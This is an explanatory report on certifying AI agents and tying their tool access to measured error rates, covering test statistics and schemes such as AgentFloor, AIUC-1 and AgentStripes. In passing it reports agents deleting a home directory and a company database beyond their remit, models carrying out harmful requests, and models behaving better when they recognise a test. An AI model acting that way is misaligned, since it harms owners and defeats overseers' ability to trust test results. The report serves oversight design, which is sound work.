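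A badly designed gate would take away the tools that help weak models most, since small models gained much of their accuracy from search and analysis tools. The break-even rule sets a very low threshold for those tools because they can do little damage. The concern is stronger when a weak model needs to change something to be useful at all, but the owner can often provide a safer version of the tool, such as one that writes drafts instead of sending messages or edits a copy of a file.

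More seriously, a gate based only on completed tasks could give the most dangerous tools to a capable model with bad dispositions. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, for example, was highly capable and ready to carry out harmful requests. Stein argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while the agent's tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions.

The gate's test can include harmful requests and chances to overstep, and it can count any violation as a failure. This helps, but a model may behave well in the test and badly elsewhere. A capable model that meant to do harm could also choose actions that do far more damage than an ordinary mistake, so H would be higher as well as q lower. Models should therefore have to pass the test to get the riskier tools, but passing should never be enough by itself, and limits on privilege should apply to every model.

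Tests may also favour large developers, because a test costs the same however many people use the model. If testing costs $50,000 (an invented figure), it adds five cents per user for a developer with a million users and $100 per user for one with 500. A large company that designs the test as well as the model has another advantage. Public tests and shared results would reduce this problem, especially for open models that many organizations use. Limiting gates to the few tools with a high H would also help, because a small developer could then offer most kinds of agent without a test. Small developers would still be at some disadvantage, as they are in other industries that require safety testing.

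### When the model changes

A test result applies only to the agent as it was tested. Feng and colleagues argue that a change to an agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can alter its behaviour enough to invalidate an autonomy certificate, a document stating how independently the agent may work. IMDA says a model update may require a full governance review, while small prompt changes can have a lighter one. A lighter review may be too lenient for weaker models, since a small change in wording can determine whether they call a tool at all.

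Not every permission has to lapse, however. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 90% chance that a new model is right 99.5% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is right only 90% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 98.55%. That is well above the 90% threshold for a tool with H at 9B, so the agent can keep that tool while the owner tests the new model. But it is below the 99% threshold for a tool with H at 99B, and each unsupervised call would lose 0.45B on average. The owner should suspend that tool, or require approval for each use, until testing is complete.

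Changing models in the middle of a task is harder to handle because the new model takes over unfinished work. When the safety system switched Guillemot's session to Opus 4.8, the agent's access stayed the same. A gate based on model names might not have prevented the deletion that followed, since Opus 4.8 is recent enough to qualify for auto mode under the cloud platforms' rule. A limit based on consequences would have been more likely to prevent it, because by default Claude Code doesn't automatically approve commands it recognizes as deleting a home directory, whichever model wrote them. But a deletion inside a script may be harder to recognize, so the surest protection would have been to run the test where the agent could not reach the real home directory.

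## How could competence tiers be tested and certified?

A competence tier could be based on testing one exact agent with a specified set of tools on a specified kind of request. A few hundred runs without a failure can show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, but the most destructive tools require far more evidence. Companies can already buy certificates for AI agents, but these mainly confirm that an agent has certain safeguards, not that it makes few enough errors to be given a particular tool.

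### What a certificate would have to name

Suppose the owner of the invented email assistant wants it to delete messages without approval. A certificate for that might contain these invented entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, with reasoning switched on |
| Scaffold | Exact version, including prompts and a limit of 20 turns |
| Tools and access | Read, draft, archive and delete, for one user's mailbox |
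| Requests | Deleting messages, in English |
| Test conditions | Some ambiguous requests, and a mail server that sometimes fails |
| Result | No wrong deletion in 3,000 test requests |
| Permission | Up to 20 deletions a day without approval |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the model, scaffold or tools change |

A certificate that named only the model would be of little use, because a different prompt or framework can change an agent's accuracy by tens of points. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which develops a private standard for agents, makes a similar argument about banks in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. It argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a bank's agent is properly controlled. The assessment, it says, should also cover prompts, tools, credentials, memory, approval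 points and spending limits. The record should also name the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, any unresolved findings, the person accountable and the events that require a new assessment. AIUC discloses that it would profit from more outside assessment, but the experiments with different prompts and frameworks support its argument.

### A ladder of test tasks

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) presents a test that could serve as a prototype for competence tiers. It has 30 tasks in six tiers, and each tier adds a new demand. All the tasks use the same eight tools, which mostly look up, compare and check records in a small invented database. A run passes only if the agent gives the right answer, uses the required tools, and does nothing forbidden, such as inventing a tool or repeating an identical call.

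Karmakar and Chatterjee tested GPT-5 and 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download. They credited a model with a tier only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval met the required success rate. The interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the results. Qwen3-14B, for example, passed 84% of its 125 runs on two-step chains, but its interval ran from 78% to 90%, so its true rate could plausibly have been below the required 80%.

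| Tier | Smallest open-weight model credited at 80% | Best open-weight score (%) | GPT-5 score and interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 4B | 100 | 80 (67–91) |
| One tool call | 3B | 96 | 98 (93–100) |
| Chain of two calls | None | 84 | 82 (71–93) |
| Choosing a path based on a result | None | 59 | 51 (36–67) |
| Combining conflicting sources | None | 36 | 42 (29–58) |
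| Long plan with lasting constraints | None | 16 | 10 (2–18) |

A model with 3 billion parameters qualified for single calls, but neither GPT-5 nor any open-weight model qualified for two-step chains. Lowering the threshold to 70% let a model with 2 billion parameters qualify for chains. On the three hardest tiers, no model met even a 60% threshold.

The results also show why a certifier would have to test each model separately. Ministral 3 14B passed 24% of the single-call runs, while the smaller 8B version passed 84%. Mistral Small 24B passed 93% of the single-call runs but only 16% of the two-step chains, perhaps because it didn't work well with the format used for tool calls.

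Settings and instructions also affected scores. Switching off reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on two-step chains by 12 points and lowered Qwen3-14B's by the same amount. On one of the hardest tasks, adding an instruction to submit the decision raised Ministral 3 8B's passes from zero to five in five runs, but had no effect on four other models.

*AgentFloor* is still far from a test for dangerous tools. It has only five tasks per tier, and none of its tools can delete a file or send money. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the low scores on the upper tiers are poor evidence about the best models of December 2026. A certifier would need to add ambiguous requests and count unwanted changes, and could borrow scenarios from ToolPrivBench to test whether an agent chooses more powerful tools than it needs.

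### Scoring more than success

Two agents with the same success rate can deserve different certificates because they can differ in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency is about whether an agent behaves the same way each time. For success and failure, the test repeats each task and finds the share of successful runs, p. The score is the average over all tasks of

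**(2p − 1)²**

Consistency is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on every task has a consistency of 0.64. A second agent that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth also has a 90% success rate, but its consistency is 1. The second agent is easier to certify, because the owner can withhold the kind of task it always fails.

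Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes include tool faults, renamed data fields and reworded instructions. For predictability, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded after each task, and the score falls as the gap between its confidence and the actual results grows. An agent with accurate confidence ratings can ask for help when it has probably failed.

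The safety score uses the same product of frequency and severity as expected harm:

**safety = 1 − share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations**

Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. A certificate could likewise set a separate minimum for safety. But their severity scale is too narrow for estimating expected harm. On that scale, a serious violation counts as only four times as bad as a minor one, while in the invented email example the worst error cost 150 times as much as the mildest. A certifier would get a better estimate by using the owner's actual costs.

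The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general assistant tasks. Newer models judged their own confidence better and broke fewer rules, but many models still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

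Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. A weak model could therefore earn a certificate for a narrow job that it does the same way every time. The team used one scaffold for each set of tasks and relied on a language model to identify violations, which limits the evidence. It is still strong enough to show that certifiers need to test a new model's reliability even when it is more accurate.

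### How many runs does a certificate need?

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that it gets through n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough runs that an agent with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives

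**n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p**

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An agent that fails once or twice during the test can still meet the same standard, but it needs more runs.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
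| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

A certificate must show that an agent's failure rate is below the limit set by the break-even rule. If an agent must be right 99.9% of the time before it may delete messages permanently, it would need to complete about 3,000 test deletions without an error. Even a model that passed all 125 of *AgentFloor*'s runs in a tier would not have shown that level of reliability.

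An agent also needs to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

Retakes raise the chance that an agent passes by luck. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test on one attempt. If its developer can run the test 14 times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 51%. A certifier therefore has to count every attempt.

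Running the model is often the cheap part of testing. Karmakar and Chatterjee paid about two cents per run for GPT-5, so 3,000 runs of that length would cost about $60. Writing thousands of different tasks with correct answers is much harder, and in a test that allows no failures, one error in the answer key would fail a perfect agent. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the collection they used because the other 24 contained errors.

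*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each higher level of autonomy should require both a higher pass mark and more test scenarios. The two go together because testing against a 99.9% pass mark takes ten times as many runs as testing against 99%. The paper presents its proposal as a design rule and leaves the numbers to engineers.

No realistic number of test runs can show that the rarest disasters are rare enough. US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers instead rely heavily on backup systems and on studying how each part can fail. Similarly, an owner whose agent could destroy the only copy of a company's data should make another copy before commissioning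 a longer test.

### What can make a clean record misleading

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but test cases often resemble one another. Suppose a certifier reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, the test contains only 30 independent observations. Zero failures would then support a failure rate below about 10% on new tasks, rather than below 0.1%.

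Something close to this happened in *AgentFloor*. GPT-5 failed nine of its 45 runs without tools, all on one of the five tasks. The published interval of 67% to 91% is about as wide as it would be for 45 unrelated tasks, so it understates the chance that five different tasks would have produced a very different score. The failures may also partly reflect the scoring, which looked for keywords that GPT-5 had paraphrased.

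The test also has to resemble the agent's real work. Qwen3-8B used powerful tools far more often when the ordinary ones failed than when they worked, so a certificate based only on tests without failures would understate how often it uses them during an outage. Adding a tool can also cause errors on tasks that the agent used to do well, so a clean record with ten tools doesn't show that the same agent will be reliable with eleven.

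Model updates are harder to notice, because a provider can change the model behind an unchanged name. The certificate should name a fixed version where the provider offers one. Otherwise, the owner can repeat a small set of checks every day. With fifty checks a day, the owner would almost certainly detect a rise in the failure rate to 10% on the first day, but would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1% that day.

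Public test items lose their value once developers can train on them or agents can look up the answers. Karmakar and Chatterjee released their tasks along with their results, so a certifier couldn't rely on those tasks for newer models. A certifier can instead keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new cases by changing names, formats and faults. These changes make memorized answers less useful, but a certifier still needs many templates because a thousand cases from one template are not independent.

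A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it recognizes 90% of the test runs and makes no errors in them, but behaves as usual in the rest. Then only about 300 of 3,000 error-free runs are informative, and they support a failure rate below 1% rather than below 0.1%. If the model recognizes every test, even a long record gives no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

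An owner could test the agent on real requests by letting it propose deletions for several months, having a careful person approve or reject each one, and counting the errors. The approval step would limit the harm. But an inattentive reviewer would miss errors and make the record look better than it is, so the owner should have someone else check a random sample.

### What existing schemes assess

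Several schemes grade or certify agents, but most assess how an organization built or controls an agent rather than how often the agent makes mistakes.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes" for how well a developer has built one released version of an agent. The rating covers 40 capabilities, nine of which act as gates. An agent that falls short on any gate can't reach the higher levels, whatever its total score. Four gates cover basics: a documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, clear tool descriptions, and no passwords in the code. The other five require that runs have a limit, that the agent doesn't hide errors, that consequential actions have controls, that outside text can't be mistaken for instructions, and that any code the agent writes runs in isolation.

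From the third stripe up, the developer must demonstrate the safety behaviours in actual runs, and the seventh stripe also requires independent testing. Naik, Poudel and colleagues rated 30 public projects on the scale using only code and documentation, so none could earn more than two stripes. Seventeen earned one, one earned two, and the other 12 had too little evidence to be placed.

The ratings are not yet very stable. When language-model judges reassessed the same evidence, 27 of 30 results stayed the same, but when they saw different files from the same projects, only 11 of 22 did. *AgentStripes* states that a level is not a certification and that owners should not use it to decide whether to deploy an agent. The levels don't measure the ability of the underlying model, so two agents with identical safeguards would earn the same level even if one made ten times as many errors.

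The scale gives little weight to whether an agent's tool set is no larger than the task needs, and more weight to least privilege. But in the version the researchers tested, a good result on least privilege could raise the score, while a poor one could not lower it. They plan to change this.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for agents. To get one, a developer would give an outside body a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a reasoned argument that the agent works at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The certificate would limit autonomy without establishing competence, because an agent that asks before every action could hold a low-level certificate and still propose terrible actions.

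Feng and colleagues also suggest a test that comes closer to measuring competence. The agent first works alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, a helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, then gives more help in each later round until the agent reaches the threshold. The test thus measures the least supervision the agent needs to perform well enough. With the break-even rule as the threshold, an owner could use such a test to determine whether an agent may use a tool alone or needs approval. The helpers would need to be as careful as the people who will later supervise the agent.

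AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, is already in use. Accredited auditors check an agent's controls, and AIUC tests the agent and then issues the certificate. The standard's section on tool calls covers tool authorization, transaction limits, and records of each call, with human approval optional. It also requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months, including attempts at unauthorized actions, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. The certificate lasts 12 months if this testing continues, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

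*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC helps the client find and fix gaps before running the tests. It therefore has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, prepares candidates, tests them and issues the result. Separate auditors, such as the British standards body BSI (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), reduce this conflict but don't remove it. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that would also benefit from wider certification.

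ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, including its policies and lines of responsibility. Sigman explains that it applies to the organization as a whole, while AIUC-1 assesses a particular deployment. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 could therefore run both reliable and error-prone agents.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In its early work, NIST asked for comments on agent security and on how to establish an agent's identity and permissions. The law firm Pillsbury notes that these initiatives are not binding regulations but often influence what supervisors and buyers expect. Standards for identity and permissions would make competence tiers easier to enforce but would not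 measure an agent's competence.

| Scheme | What it assesses | What a tool owner learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStripes* | One released version of an agent | Which safeguards it has, and how strong the evidence is | Research proposal, not validated |
| Autonomy certificates | An agent in a stated environment | How independently it may work | Proposal |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent deployment | Whether it meets the standard's controls and tests | In use |
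| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organization | How it manages its AI | In use |
| NIST's agent work | Security, identity and permissions | How access rules might apply to agents | Voluntary, in development |

Naik, Poudel and colleagues also describe a prototype from MLCommons, an industry group, that grades an agent separately for each task by its benchmark results. In principle this is closer to a competence tier, because an agent could qualify for one job without qualifying for another.

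### Renewal and revocation

Airline pilots already work under a system of this kind. Besides a licence, a pilot needs a type rating for the aircraft they fly, earned through training and a practical test, usually in a simulator. Under European rules, a type rating normally lasts a year and the pilot must pass a proficiency check to keep it. The authorities can also suspend or revoke a rating. Moving to another version of the same aircraft may require only training in the differences.

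A certificate for an agent could work much the same way, with one rating for each high-risk tool, a yearly test, and smaller tests after limited changes. AIUC also favours retesting only the affected parts after a change, provided the owner can show that the rest is unchanged. Its reasons for a new assessment include a different model, prompt, tool or credential, higher transaction limits, a serious incident and a near miss. *AgentStripes* is stricter about new releases, since a result lapses with each one. Evidence from runs that depend on an outside model also lapses when that model changes, and no result should be reused after 12 months without a reassessment.

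Certifying an agent differs from certifying a pilot because copies of an agent share the same faults. An accident at one company may therefore be a reason to suspend the agent's certificate everywhere until someone has found the cause.

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 39% chance of failing at least once in its first 500 real tasks, so one ordinary failure does not show that its certificate was wrong. The chance of three or more failures is only about 1.4%, so three failures are a good reason to suspend the certificate and test again. If an error does severe damage, the owner should suspend the tool at once, because waiting for two more could do far more harm than a few days of manual work.

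### Who tests, and who enforces the result

Feng and colleagues suggest that government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit organizations such as METR, or companies could issue certificates. Even with a certificate, an owner would need to check the agent on local data and requests. AIUC warns that if organizations rely on a few assessors or methods, one flawed test could give many of them the same false confidence.

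Software has to check each tool call before it takes effect, because a certificate doesn't stop an agent from making the call. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes such a check for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an owner can add to an agent. Each skill has a level: unverified, declared, tested or formally proved. With an unverified skill, a person must approve every irreversible call. Once the skill has passed adversarial tests, the agent can make the irreversible calls on the skill's approved list without asking. The software records every call, and the agent can't raise a skill's level.

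This has the structure of a competence gate, but it assigns the level to the skill rather than to the model using it. A weak and a strong model with the same tested skill would get the same freedom, although the weak model might follow the skill's instructions much less reliably. The agent's model would need its own test result for each kind of irreversible call.

The software must also respond when a certificate lapses mid-task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent's current authority a version number and attaches that number to each approved action. In one example, a trading agent receives approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit, and the version changes to 42. The gateway then rejects the order, which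 needs fresh approval under the new limit.

Such a system could have reconsidered the agent's access when the model changed in Guillemot's session, before the agent ran another command. Shajari tested the design only with simulated trading, so its usefulness for coding or email agents is unproven. The design also requires someone to specify in advance which changes matter.

The safest place to check an agent's permission is the system that holds the data or money. A check in the scaffold would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent reached the hosting company directly. If the mail server, database or payment service does the check itself, the agent can't avoid it by finding another route. The service could issue a credential that works only for the certified actions and stops working when the certificate expires.

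Few organizations seem to connect these parts yet. Claude Code limits auto mode to specific named models rather than to models that reach a certain test score. AIUC-1 requires regular tests of tool calls but leaves the buyer to decide whether an agent's remaining risk is acceptable. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certification to its registry of providers in June, so buyers can look up who holds a certificate. However, a listing doesn't change which tools an agent can use.

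None of these schemes uses a measured error rate to decide whether an agent gets a particular tool. In an October 2026 literature search of 1,659 records, Naik, Poudel and colleagues verified only two other schemes that grade an individual agent, one of them the MLCommons prototype. They were looking for ways to assess agents, not for rules about access, and companies may have internal rules that they don't publish. A public scheme that ties tool access to error rates may exist, but it is not yet common practice. A payment service or cloud provider could start one by refusing high-risk calls from any agent without a current test result for that kind of call.
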